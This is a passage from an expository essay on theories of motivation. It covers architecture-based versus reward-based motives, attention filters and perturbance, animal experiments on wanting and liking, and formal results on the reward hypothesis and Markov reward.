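| A baby 4 metres from a ditch runs towards it | 3 | Gets in | Shut out | Shut out |
| A baby is dead | 9 | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |

While the nursemaid is dealing with the overcrowding, the filter admits the warning about the baby sitting still and blocks the one about the running baby, because its rule uses distance and ignores speed. If the running baby covers a metre a second, its signal will reach the threshold after 1.6 seconds, when it is 2.4 metres from the edge. A nanny who needs three seconds to reach it will then be too late, although she would have been in time if the nursemaid had sent her at once. During the rescue, the only signal the filter admits is about a dead baby. The body needs to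 be removed because it makes other babies more likely to fall ill, but that could wait until the rescue is over.

A better rule would use the time until the baby reaches the ditch. If insistence were 24 divided by that time in seconds, the running baby would score 6 and pass the filter, while the sitting baby would score 0. The nanny would then have to compare the baby's positions at two moments, which takes a little longer. The rule would also miss a sitting baby that another baby was about to push. A designer could keep adding such factors, but a rule that never made a mistake would take as much work as the full assessment that the filter is meant to spare the agent.

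Lowering the threshold would let in the signal about the running baby along with many trivial ones, which would slow the nursemaid's response to all of them. The best threshold depends on how often signals arrive and how bad each kind of mistake would be, so a filter that works well in a quiet nursery may be dangerous in a crowded one.

### Agents with alarms and motivations

Several researchers turned ideas like these into more exact designs. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, addressed the fact that an agent often discovers a goal long before it should act on it, which the nursery scenario mostly leaves out. Other goals recur daily or weekly. His example is an agent that manages a warehouse, with goals that include keeping the rooms tidy and the shelves stocked.

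Norman attached an alarm to each goal. The alarm's strength changes over time, and the planner considers the goal when the alarm reaches a threshold. Opportunities, dangers and other commitments can change the alarm's strength, so a goal may come up early if the agent has a good chance to achieve it. The agent adjusts its threshold to control how often alarms go off. This prevents what Norman called cognitive overload, in which the planner has so many goals to consider that it spends most of its time on bookkeeping.

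Norman wrote a prototype and simulated the alarm machinery from 6 a.m. on a Monday to 5 a.m. the next day. A setting that appears to be the threshold starts at 5, rises to 7.5 by 11 a.m., returns to 5 by 8 p.m. and falls to 2.5 in the early hours, as a filter's threshold should if the day is busy and the night is quiet. The simulation shows that the mechanism can be programmed and run through a changing day, but not that people direct their attention in the same way.

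Luck and d'Inverno's *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (1998) defines agents formally in Z, a mathematical notation for describing software. An agent is an object that serves a goal, so even a table is an agent when someone uses it to hold up a computer. An autonomous agent must also generate goals from its own motivations, such as hunger, curiosity or greed. Greed may give rise to a specific goal, such as robbing a bank, but doesn't itself specify what to do.

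In one model, each motivation has a kind, a strength and a setting for whether that strength is fixed. Hunger, for example, has a variable strength that increases while the agent goes without food and decreases when it eats. The agent also has a store of known goals. A function scores any set of these goals by how much satisfying it would affect the agent's motivations, given the goals the agent already has. The agent adopts the set with the highest score, and it can drop goals by a similar calculation.

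The specification defines exactly which goals the agent should adopt but gives no method for finding them in time. A store of 20 goals has 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million. An agent that checked every subset would suffer the overload that Norman's alarms and the nursemaid's filter are meant to prevent. Luck and d'Inverno intended their model to be abstract enough for others to add more detailed mechanisms, so this omission is not an error. The model's use of a single number is a more serious difference from Beaudoin and Sloman, who denied that a common scale is generally available.

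These questions were still open long afterwards. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) used the term "goal reasoning" for the study of agents that can deliberate about and select their own objectives. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022), in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*, still described goal management as an unsolved problem. They listed several operations that an agent must be able to perform on its goals, including selecting, changing, delegating and monitoring them.

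### Do goals have to come from needs?

Nick Hawes's *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) divides the problem of motivation into three parts, which are useful for comparing such designs. Encoding drives means representing what the system needs. Goal generation means producing particular goals from those drives and the current situation. Goal selection means determining which goals the system will act on. For example, a household robot might have a drive to keep its battery charged. When the charge falls, it could generate the goal of reaching the charger in the hall, and then have to choose between that goal and answering the door.

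Here is how the three parts apply to the agents described so far:

| Agent | Encoded drives | How goals arise | How the agent selects among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying agent | None | A generator copies a recent event | It takes any desire |
| Nursemaid | None apart from its generators and preferences | Something detects a problem, such as a low battery | A filter, then assessment and scheduling |
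| Norman's agent | Motives, such as having the warehouse fully stocked | Changes in the warehouse or regular cycles produce them | Alarms compete to pass a threshold |
| Luck and d'Inverno's agents | Motivations with strengths, such as hunger | They come from a store of known goals | The set with the greatest effect on motivations wins |

The nursemaid is the hardest of these to classify. Its designers gave it the role of keeping as many babies as possible well, and Beaudoin and Sloman counted its disposition to look after each baby as a source of motives. Its generators can work directly from facts about batteries and ditches, so it doesn't need a stored level of concern that rises while a baby is in danger and falls after a rescue. Someone could still call the disposition a drive.

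Hawes described goals as arising from drives, which suits a robot whose designer can list its needs in advance. The copying agent shows that goals can also arise without any encoded need. An agent with encoded needs may still have architecture-based motives. For example, a hunger level above 7 could trigger a motive to find food, with no estimate of how much good the food would do. Luck and d'Inverno's agents are closer to reward-based motivation because they adopt goals according to the expected effect of satisfying them.

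### When a motive will not go away

A filter can also fail over a long period by repeatedly letting in a motive that the agent has already considered and rejected. Suppose a student has decided not to call a former girlfriend. Her name on a book or a song on the radio triggers the motive generator, and the motive to call her is insistent enough to pass the filter, so he has to reject it again. His decision has not changed the generator or the quick estimate of insistence, so the same thing will happen next time.

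Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, called such states "perturbance", meaning a partial or total loss of control of attention. None of the student's mechanisms has the function of producing perturbance. The preoccupation results from how they interact, though each may be doing its own job. An agent must have some control of its attention to lose it, so a purely reactive insect could not be in this state, however often a stimulus triggered its reactions.

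Beaudoin and Sloman's earlier account focuses on the tendency of thoughts and motives to interrupt. A man in love may think only of his work during a very demanding task, because the threshold for interruption is high, and still have motives that would distract him from anything easier. Likewise, under the invented formula, a motive with an insistence of 4 does not reach the agent's attention during a task with a threshold of 5, but does when the agent is idle. Grieving people might therefore find that thoughts of their loss come most often when they have little to do, though other theories of attention could also explain this.

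Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed a rival theory in which emotions have their own mechanism, with special signals that switch the mind into a mode such as anger or anxiety when a plan's prospects change significantly. Beaudoin and Sloman objected that prospects change all the time without any emotion, and that people can calmly revise even their most important plans. Their own theory needs no separate emotional system, because perturbance can arise in any agent with the right sort of motives, filters and deliberation.

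In *MINDER1*, Wright and Sloman (1997) tested whether perturbance would arise in a working program. MINDER1 is a simulated agent with limited resources in a changing environment that implements part of the Birmingham architecture for managing motives and attention. They reported that perturbance could emerge from interactions between its parts. They called the architecture "protoemotional" because they took perturbance to be characteristic of many emotional states. The result supports the claim that this kind of architecture is enough to produce this pattern of interruption, but it doesn't show that human emotions arise in the same way or that the program felt anything.

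Wright and colleagues used grief as their main human example. On their account, attachment to another person involves many parts of the mind. A man who has been married for forty years has motives to tell his wife news and to buy the tea she likes, as well as plans and habits that assume she will be there. When she dies, he learns it at once, but that doesn't remove all the generators of these motives. Hearing news still triggers the motive to tell her, and each time he has to remember that he can't. Grief lasts because many separate structures in his mind have to change, and he may discover some of them only when they produce another motive.

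Beaudoin's later essay *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?* likewise describes grief as perturbance during the dismantling of attachment structures. In *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, he describes a 2020 paper he wrote with Sylwia Hyniewska and Monika Pudlo that connects the idea to research on obsession and other repetitive thought.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd gave a much briefer example of perturbance in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. He was writing the commentary while his one-year-old daughter opened and closed a cabinet door. Passages on loss in the paper he was answering made him think how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved. He felt a pang of love for her and stopped thinking about the paper. If both this moment and years of mourning count as perturbance, the concept alone cannot explain why grief lasts, and the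 explanation depends on the further claim about attachment.

Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in a commentary with the same title, criticised perturbance and self-control as well as the account of grief. They thought that treating grief only as a need to reorganise the mind left out other functions it might have in emotional life and motivation. Crying, for example, might bring help from relatives, whether or not it helped the mourner revise their plans. A commentary on the 1996 paper also contains the objection that a theory of information processing is narrower than a theory of motive processing, and too narrow to explain human emotions. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin could accept that grief has other functions and still hold that it interrupts people because old motives persist. To test that explanation, psychologists would need to find out whether the interruptions follow particular habits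 and plans that involved the dead person, and whether each kind of interruption fades as the mourner changes the habit behind it.

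## Do people and animals always act for pleasure?

The widower who keeps wanting to tell his wife the news gets no pleasure from that motive, and it hurts him each time it returns. Psychological hedonism, the view that every action ultimately aims at the agent's own pleasure or relief from pain, can still explain his behavior. A hedonist could say that he turns to speak because he expects comfort, forgetting for a moment that none will come. Hedonism is a claim about what people aim at, not what they get, so his disappointment doesn't refute it. Visits to the dentist don't refute it either, since a hedonist can say that people go to avoid worse pain later.

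Hedonism is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. One is that an animal pursues only what it has learned from experience to be rewarding, whether or not it feels anything. The other is that an animal pursues only what some signal in its brain marks as rewarding, even if it has neither learned nor felt that it is. An experiment on animals may count against any of these three claims, but few count against more than one.

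### Butler's objection and the hedonist's reply

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that much pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. People who wanted only pleasure would therefore enjoy very little. A father may be delighted to hear that his son has passed an exam, but the same news about a stranger would not please him. His delight depends on his already wanting his son to pass.

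The argument doesn't cover every pleasure. A sweet taste can please someone who didn't want anything sweet, and a hedonist can use such cases. A child enjoys her first piece of cake, learns that cake tastes good, and from then on wants cake.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has set out the hedonist's best reply. Butler showed that a child's desire for cake comes before the pleasure of satisfying it, but he didn't show why the child has the desire. She may want the cake only because she expects to enjoy it. Butler's argument therefore works against the claim that people desire only pleasure, but not against the claim that all their other desires derive from the desire for pleasure.

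The reply is less convincing about the father, because it has to explain why his son's success pleased him. If it pleased him because earlier successes led to cheerful dinners and praise from the neighbours, then the exam should matter to him only as a way to get more of those. Suppose he must choose between two outcomes and will forget having chosen. Either his son passes but the father hears that he failed, or his son fails but the father hears that he passed. Many parents would say they prefer the first, although they would expect less pleasure from it.

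A hedonist can answer that the second option feels terrible when the father chooses, and that he picks the first to escape this feeling. However, the thought of his son failing presumably hurts because he already wants his son to pass. A feeling can also influence a choice without being its goal. The hedonist may still insist that the father's real aim was relief, and what people say about imaginary choices is too weak as evidence to rule that out.

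Butler's argument raises the question of where the first desires come from, and architecture-based motivation offers an answer. A mechanism might produce concern for a child whenever a parent recognises the child as their own, and the parent would then feel pleasure when things went well for the child.

### Rats that learned a maze before they found food in it

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. The rats that always found food improved steadily, while those that never did improved only a little. The third group made about as many errors as the rats that never found food until food appeared, then quickly caught up with the group that had always found it and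 did slightly better (Ormrod, 2008).

The rats must have learned much of the maze's layout during the ten days without food in the maze, because a single meal could not have taught them all of it. Tolman called this latent learning because it didn't yet show in their behaviour. According to Ormrod, the result cast doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals learn responses because satisfying consequences follow them.

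The experiment is therefore evidence that acquiring knowledge doesn't require learned reward, but we can infer little from it about motives. Tolman and Honzik did not establish why the unfed rats walked through the maze, and hungry rats may well have been looking for food. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the rats enjoyed exploring or that their brains produced a reward signal.

The experimenters may also have rewarded the rats without intending to. *Tell me why*, an article about episodic memory, attributes the unfed rats' slight improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze. This could also explain how the late-fed rats learned the route, since they too got out each day. It would not explain why their errors fell so sharply once they found food, unless they already knew more than they had been using. The experiment therefore still supports a distinction between what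 an animal knows and what it does with that knowledge, but it does not show that the rats learned without any reward.

Later work suggests that latent learning is robust but uneven. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that rats showed it even when one-way doors kept them from retracing their steps. It also describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which the arrangement of the unrewarded days affected how well rats learned once there was food. Some rats had only got used to being confined, while others had explored for five days, with each trial ending where food would later be.

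Tolman later claimed that rats form a map of their surroundings. In one of his best-known tests of this claim, the sunburst maze, 56 rats learned a winding path to food and then had to find a shortcut when the experimenters blocked that path. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and found little evidence of shortcutting. This does not undermine the 1930 result, because latent learning requires much less than a map.

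### Monkeys, puzzles and the motive to be effective

In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that rhesus monkeys kept opening a mechanical puzzle even though doing so gave them no food and no way out. The puzzle was a set of metal latches and pins that had to be undone in the right order. Four monkeys had it in their cages, fully assembled, for twelve days, while four others had the same pieces already undone. The first four became much better at opening it than the others. When the experimenters later added food, performance got worse.

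This experiment is more direct evidence than Tolman's rat experiments that animals can act without a learned reward, because it measured what the monkeys chose to do. Nobody had taught them that opening latches leads to food. But there were only eight monkeys, and a caged monkey has little else to do. They may also have enjoyed handling the latches, so the result is not evidence that animals can act without pleasure. The Harlow group explained the behaviour by a "manipulation drive", which could be a mechanism that produces motives to handle things or one that makes handling them pleasant.

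Edward Deci, a social psychologist, found something similar in people. In one experiment, students solved block puzzles, and he measured how long they kept playing with them during a break. Students he had paid for solving puzzles played less after the payments stopped. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes the three experiments Deci published in 1971 and his conclusion that rewards weaken intrinsic motivation when people feel controlled by them. This result counts against the view that each reward simply adds to the appeal of an activity, but a hedonist can easily accept it by saying that payment made the puzzles less fun.

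Robert White drew such findings together in a 1959 article, *Motivation Reconsidered*. Hunger and thirst each involve a bodily lack that eating or drinking relieves. White could find no such lack behind exploring, handling objects and playing, and no act that completes them. Children and young animals do these things most when they are fed and rested. He concluded that they have a separate motive to affect their surroundings, which he called effectance. Its biological use is to build competence, which White defined as "the ability to interact effectively with the environment" (*competence motivation*).

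In a history of motivation theories, Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace ideas like White's back to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that exploring and being active are innate in animals. He also mentioned the "pleasure of being a cause".

A baby who bangs a spoon on different surfaces learns from what she does without aiming to learn, as the copying robot does. White thought she was aiming for a feeling of efficacy, which a hedonist can count as a pleasure. Sloman's theory allows for a baby with no such aim, in whom the sound of the spoon triggers a motive to make that sound again. White's argument counts against the view that all motives come from bodily needs, but it doesn't settle whether the baby's motive depends on pleasure.

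Researchers are still working out exactly what the motive is. In *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2025) propose using computational models to develop the account of competence in self-determination theory, which grew out of Deci's work. They also focus on optimal challenge, roughly a task that is neither too easy nor too hard. A programmer who models optimal challenge has to specify how the program chooses a task, which the verbal theory can leave open. The program might predict how satisfying each task will be and pick the one with the highest score. Or it might generate a motive to try any task at which it has been succeeding about half the time, without predicting satisfaction.

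### Wanting something without liking it

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson measured pleasure separately from pursuit. When a rat tastes sugar, it sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, and when it tastes something bitter, it gapes and shakes its head. Berridge and Robinson call the positive reactions "liking". They use "wanting" to mean that a reward, or a cue for it, is hard for the animal to ignore and draws the animal towards it. They put both words in quotation marks to show that neither implies a conscious feeling.

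For an experiment reported in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, from rats' brains. The rats would not feed themselves and would have starved without help. But when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats still showed the usual signs of "liking" it. The loss of dopamine had removed their motivation to eat but not their reaction to the taste. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, also by Berridge and Robinson, adds that large and robust brain systems produce "wanting", while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile ones that do not need dopamine. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as another component of reward, separable from both.

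The starving rats show only that pleasure is not enough to produce pursuit. People often cite this work as a refutation of hedonism, but hedonism is the view that there is no pursuit without pleasure. The relevant cases are animals that "want" more without "liking" more. In 1991, for example, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus. The stimulation did not make the rats' reactions to sugar any more positive, and if anything the rats looked more disgusted.

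This is the best evidence in this section against the claim that motivation requires pleasure, but a hedonist still has two replies. The first is that tongue movements may not reflect what a rat feels. The second is that hedonism concerns the pleasure an agent expects, so the stimulated rat might eat because it wrongly expects to enjoy the food. The second reply is hard to test in a rat, and it requires electrical stimulation to produce an expectation of pleasure that persists through repeated mouthfuls the rat doesn't enjoy. The evidence does not count against the need for a reward signal, because the systems behind "wanting" may carry one.

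### A cue for a taste that rats had always disliked

If pursuit depends on learned reward, an animal should avoid a cue that has only been followed by something nasty. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats and a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, and then the solution flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything to receive the solutions. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

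After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that had never been followed by anything, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

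The rats had only ever found the salt unpleasant, so past reward could not explain their approach. Five days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though their latest taste of the concentrated solution had been pleasant because they lacked sodium at the time. Predictions based on learned value were therefore wrong both times, and the study is strong evidence that motivation does not require learned reward.

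The salt-lever experiment is weaker evidence against the need for pleasure. More than 80% of the rats showed "liking" reactions towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt in their new bodily state. A hedonist could say that the remembered taste had become pleasant to think of and that this drew them to the lever. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the general phenomenon, alliesthesia, in which a change in the body makes the same thing more or less pleasant. Warmth, for example, is more pleasant to someone who is cold. Since the rats approached at once and the reactions came later, the pleasure may instead have been an effect of "wanting" the lever or a separate result of the same bodily change, but the timing of facial movements isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

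Robinson and Berridge also kept a kind of reward value in their explanation. In their model, the pull of a cue is r + log κ, plus a term for later events, where r is the cue's learned value and κ reflects the current state of the brain. In a familiar state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the brain's state adds nothing to the learned value. With invented numbers, if r is −2 and κ rises to 100, the natural logarithm of κ is about 4.6 and r + log κ is about +2.6. But a lever that signalled nothing, with an r of 0, would then score 4.6 and be even more attractive. So κ must apply only to cues for salt, and this restriction has to come from the rat's memory of what the lever signalled.

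The rats' behavior was also simpler than the copying robot's. Chewing the metal lever brought them no salt and required no planning. Robinson and Berridge point out that in other experiments, rats with a new salt appetite failed to choose actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it again. The rats' attraction to the salt lever may therefore be only a component of a motive. It depends on a trigger and a bodily state, as the output of a motive generator does, but the study does not show that the rats represented an outcome they could pursue by different means.

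### Could an unseen reward explain the results?

A defender of reward can answer every one of these experiments by saying that the animal received a reward inside its brain. The answer is plausible, since brains clearly do produce such signals, but it carries more weight when somebody says what the reward was and how to look for it:

| Experiment | Possible unseen reward | A way to look for it |
|---|---|---|
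| Tolman and Honzik's rats | Getting out of the maze | Take some rats out at random places instead of at the end |
| The Harlow group's monkeys | Enjoyment of handling things, or relief from boredom | Give the monkeys plenty of other things to do |
| Deci's students | Enjoyment of the puzzles | Ask them, and compare their answers with how long they play |
| Robinson and Berridge's rats | Expected relief from a lack of sodium | Record dopamine activity when the lever first appears |

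The evidence for an unseen reward is strongest for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of rats. When the rats had enough sodium, tasting salt lowered the neurons' activity below normal, and the rats licked less. After sodium depletion, they licked vigorously, and the activity peaked higher than the experimenters had seen with sugar. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge looked for traces of brain activity at the moment of the cue. The salt lever and the lack of sodium together produced large increases in several reward regions, including the one that contains many of these dopamine neurons. These traces show where cells were active, but not whether the activity represented an expected benefit.

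Researchers have also modelled salt appetite as reward-seeking. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a standard reinforcement-learning agent a function that measures how far the body is from its proper balance, so that salt is rewarding when it corrects a lack. To explain why the rats first approached the lever before tasting salt in the new state, such a model would also need an advance estimate of the salt's benefit. A simpler mechanism could make the rat approach any cue for salt whenever its sodium is low, without estimating the benefit. The 2013 study fits either design, so it is not evidence against the need for a reward signal, and neither are the other experiments.

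If the only evidence for an unseen reward is that the animal acted, the claim that it acted for that reward can't be tested. This leaves open whether a formal theory of reward can avoid the problem, and whether experiments that make an outcome less attractive would help.

### Addictions and obsessions

Sloman conjectured that some addictions and obsessions might involve architecture-based motivation. For example, a woman who washes her hands forty times a day may know that they are clean and take no pleasure in washing. Perhaps touching a door handle triggers a generator that produces the motive to wash, whatever she believes. But many people with such compulsions say that washing relieves their anxiety for a while, and hedonists would expect them to seek that relief. The conjecture would gain support if the urge stayed as strong after washing had stopped bringing any relief, though a stubborn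 habit could also explain this.

In Berridge and Robinson's more developed theory, addiction is essentially an excessive increase in "wanting", which repeated drug use causes by making the brain respond too strongly to drug cues. "Liking" need not increase too, so a person may crave a drug he barely enjoys any more. If the theory is right, addiction is evidence that motivation does not require pleasure. But it is a poor example of motivation without learned reward, because the cues usually gain their power through earlier rewarding experiences with the drug. In the salt study, Robinson and Berridge suggested that people might "want" drugs even when they know the experience will be unpleasant. This is only an analogy, because they gave their rats salt and sugar, not addictive drugs.

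### Can a being without pleasure or pain be harmed?

The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Suppose a Vulcan has worked for thirty years on a mathematical proof because she judges it worth finding, and someone burns her notes. She feels no distress. If only pleasure and suffering matter morally, nothing bad has happened to her. Luke Roelofs rejects that view, and also the view that any kind of consciousness is enough to matter. Roelofs argues that moral status depends on motivating consciousness, meaning experience that presents its subject with reasons to act. The Vulcan experiences the unfinished proof as something to work on, so burning her notes arguably harms her. A critic can reply that it harms only the project, because her life feels no worse to her afterwards. *Sentience,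 Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) also uses Vulcans to examine whether well-being requires experiences that feel good or bad. Nothing in the copying robot's design implies that it is conscious. Blocking its path to the ball would frustrate its motive, but on Roelofs's view that alone would give no reason to think anyone had harmed it.

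## Can every motive be redescribed as seeking reward?

The claim that all behaviour aims at an unseen reward also has a mathematical version, which is much harder to deny. For any fixed way of behaving, someone can define a reward that this behaviour maximises. If that were enough to make a motive reward-based, the copying robot would be seeking reward, and Sloman's counterexample would fail.

The argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward from a component called the critic. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

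### A reward that fits any behaviour

Take any policy π, and let the reward for action a in state s be

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No step gives a reward above 1, so π is optimal. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10. An agent that departs from π on its first action and then follows it would get 9.

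To apply this to the copying robot, we have to define a state by what the robot has recently seen, its stored desires and its current intention, as well as by the positions of objects. Suppose that a ball is lying under a chair. If the robot has just watched a child roll it there, it will try to make the ball roll. If the ball has been there since yesterday, the robot will leave it alone. The ball, the chair and the robot are in the same positions in both cases, so a reward that depended only on positions would have to be given for two different actions in the same state. With the fuller definition, the reward is 1 when the robot reaches under the chair, 1 when it fetches the stick, and so on, and the robot maximises reward perfectly.

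The derivation is correct, but it doesn't explain why the robot rolls the ball, because whoever writes the reward must already know what the robot does in each state. If the robot had smashed the chair instead, the same method would have produced a reward for smashing chairs. The method also works for a doorbell, or for a robot that follows a list of random actions written in advance. Since it fits any behaviour, its success with one agent is no evidence that the agent seeks reward.

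This kind of reward also can't be used to predict what the robot will do. If the kitchen has a broom instead of a stick, the list of rewards has no entry for that state until somebody sees what the robot does. But if we know that the robot has the stored desire "the ball rolls" and believes that brooms can push things, we can predict that it will fetch the broom.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar problem in reinforcement learning. It objects to defining goals by behaviour because an intelligent agent would then have nothing to compute. The agent would only have to carry out the policy that defines its goal, or express that policy in another form.

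Some rewards do explain behaviour. "One point for every cup in the cupboard" is much shorter than a list of everything a tidying robot does, and it gives a testable prediction of what the robot will do in a kitchen it has never seen. But even such a reward may describe an agent's behaviour without describing what produces it. A marble in a bowl moves as if it were rewarded for getting lower, although nothing in the marble registers a reward. Showing that an agent's motives are reward-based also requires evidence that a forecast or signal of reward helps to select them.

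### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that having any goal or purpose amounts to trying to maximise the expected total of a single number, the reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesised further that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and knowledge, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Someone could accept Sutton's claim about goals and still doubt that maximising reward would produce all those abilities.

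Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. They represented a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can match these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
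- **Transitivity:** the preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a 30% chance of an apple to a 30% chance of a banana, when it will get chocolate otherwise in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if the agent likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
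- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which can depend on the experience.

The first four axioms come from the classic theory of utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a utility u exists for every history, and this is enough to define a reward of a kind. Each new experience earns the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. If the utility goes from 0 to 2, then to 5, then down to 4, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 4. But working out such a reward may require remembering everything that has ever happened to the agent. The fifth axiom removes this need. It allows the utility of a history that starts with experience t and continues with h to be written as

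u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) depends on t alone. Researchers call such a reward Markov.

Beaudoin and Sloman's claims about human motives conflict with several of these axioms. They thought that people's preferences can be circular, which transitivity forbids, and that people often have no common scale for comparing goals, which makes completeness doubtful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that a reward function can only encode goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable options. The committee member who opposes any proposal involving unjustified discrimination would violate continuity if he refused even a one-in-a-million chance of passing such a proposal, because no gamble that included it would be exactly as good as a harmless alternative.

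Bowling and colleagues answered some of this. They held that no coherent goal can involve circular preferences, and that people's irrational behaviour comes from how they pursue their goals, not from the goals themselves. They may be right about circular preferences, but the committee member doesn't seem irrational.

When someone's preferences do satisfy all five axioms, a matching reward exists, but the person need not contain a critic that produces it or choose motives by forecasting it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences between policies to what its sentences mean. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps express, because doubling every utility and adding 3 leaves all the preferences unchanged.

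Different representations can also express nearly the same goal. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a person can aim to eat out less or to cook at home more. The second aim may be a better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can ultimately be expressed as preferences of some kind. If so, the copying robot's goals can be expressed that way too. But Sloman's claim was about what an agent represents and how it came to represent it, and expressing a goal as preferences doesn't specify either.

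### Goals that a simple reward can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer who must choose a reward that will make a learner perform a particular task. They proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward can do this.

Here is a version of one of their examples. A robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and can hum or whistle in each. Alice wants it to make a different sound in each room but doesn't mind which goes where. Let a and b be the rewards for humming and whistling in the kitchen, and c and d the rewards for humming and whistling in the hall:

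| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Reward for one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hum in the kitchen, whistle in the hall | Yes | a + d |
| Whistle in the kitchen, hum in the hall | Yes | b + c |
| Hum in both | No | a + c |
| Whistle in both | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies earn a total of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Whatever rewards Alice picks, then, the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the rewards in the hall doesn't change this. Alice can solve the problem by including the robot's last sound in the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next sound is different. The copying robot's state similarly had to include what it had just seen.

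Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derived exact conditions for when a matching reward exists in three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the agent should avoid risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argued, against Silver and colleagues, that a single number is the wrong basis for a general theory of intelligence.

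None of this prevents us from redescribing a single agent's behaviour as seeking reward. If a robot always hums in the kitchen and whistles in the hall, we can describe it as seeking a reward of 1 for each of those actions. That reward fits what the robot does, but it misrepresents what Alice wanted because it gives nothing to the other acceptable policy.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples does limit how far motives can be redescribed as seeking reward. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they always earn the same return from the starting state, so no reward can make one better than the other. For example, two robots might push balls around a kitchen with no furniture. If a chair blocked its arm, one would fetch a stick and the other would give up. Without a chair there, both earn the same total under any reward. Yet they differ in whether they can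 plan a way round an obstacle, which is much of what distinguishes a motive from a reflex.

### Why the best internal reward may differ from fitness

A defender of reward can drop the general argument and claim instead that animals contain critics. Barto recommends thinking of the critic as part of an animal's nervous system, because food is an object in the world, whereas the brain produces the reward signal. We then need to know which reward signals evolution would favour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' axioms but distinguishes a goal that operates across generations from goals within a lifetime, such as a bacterium's regulation of its temperature. It describes the lifetime goals as instrumental, but they are not derived motives, because the bacterium hasn't worked out that regulating its temperature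 will serve a further goal.

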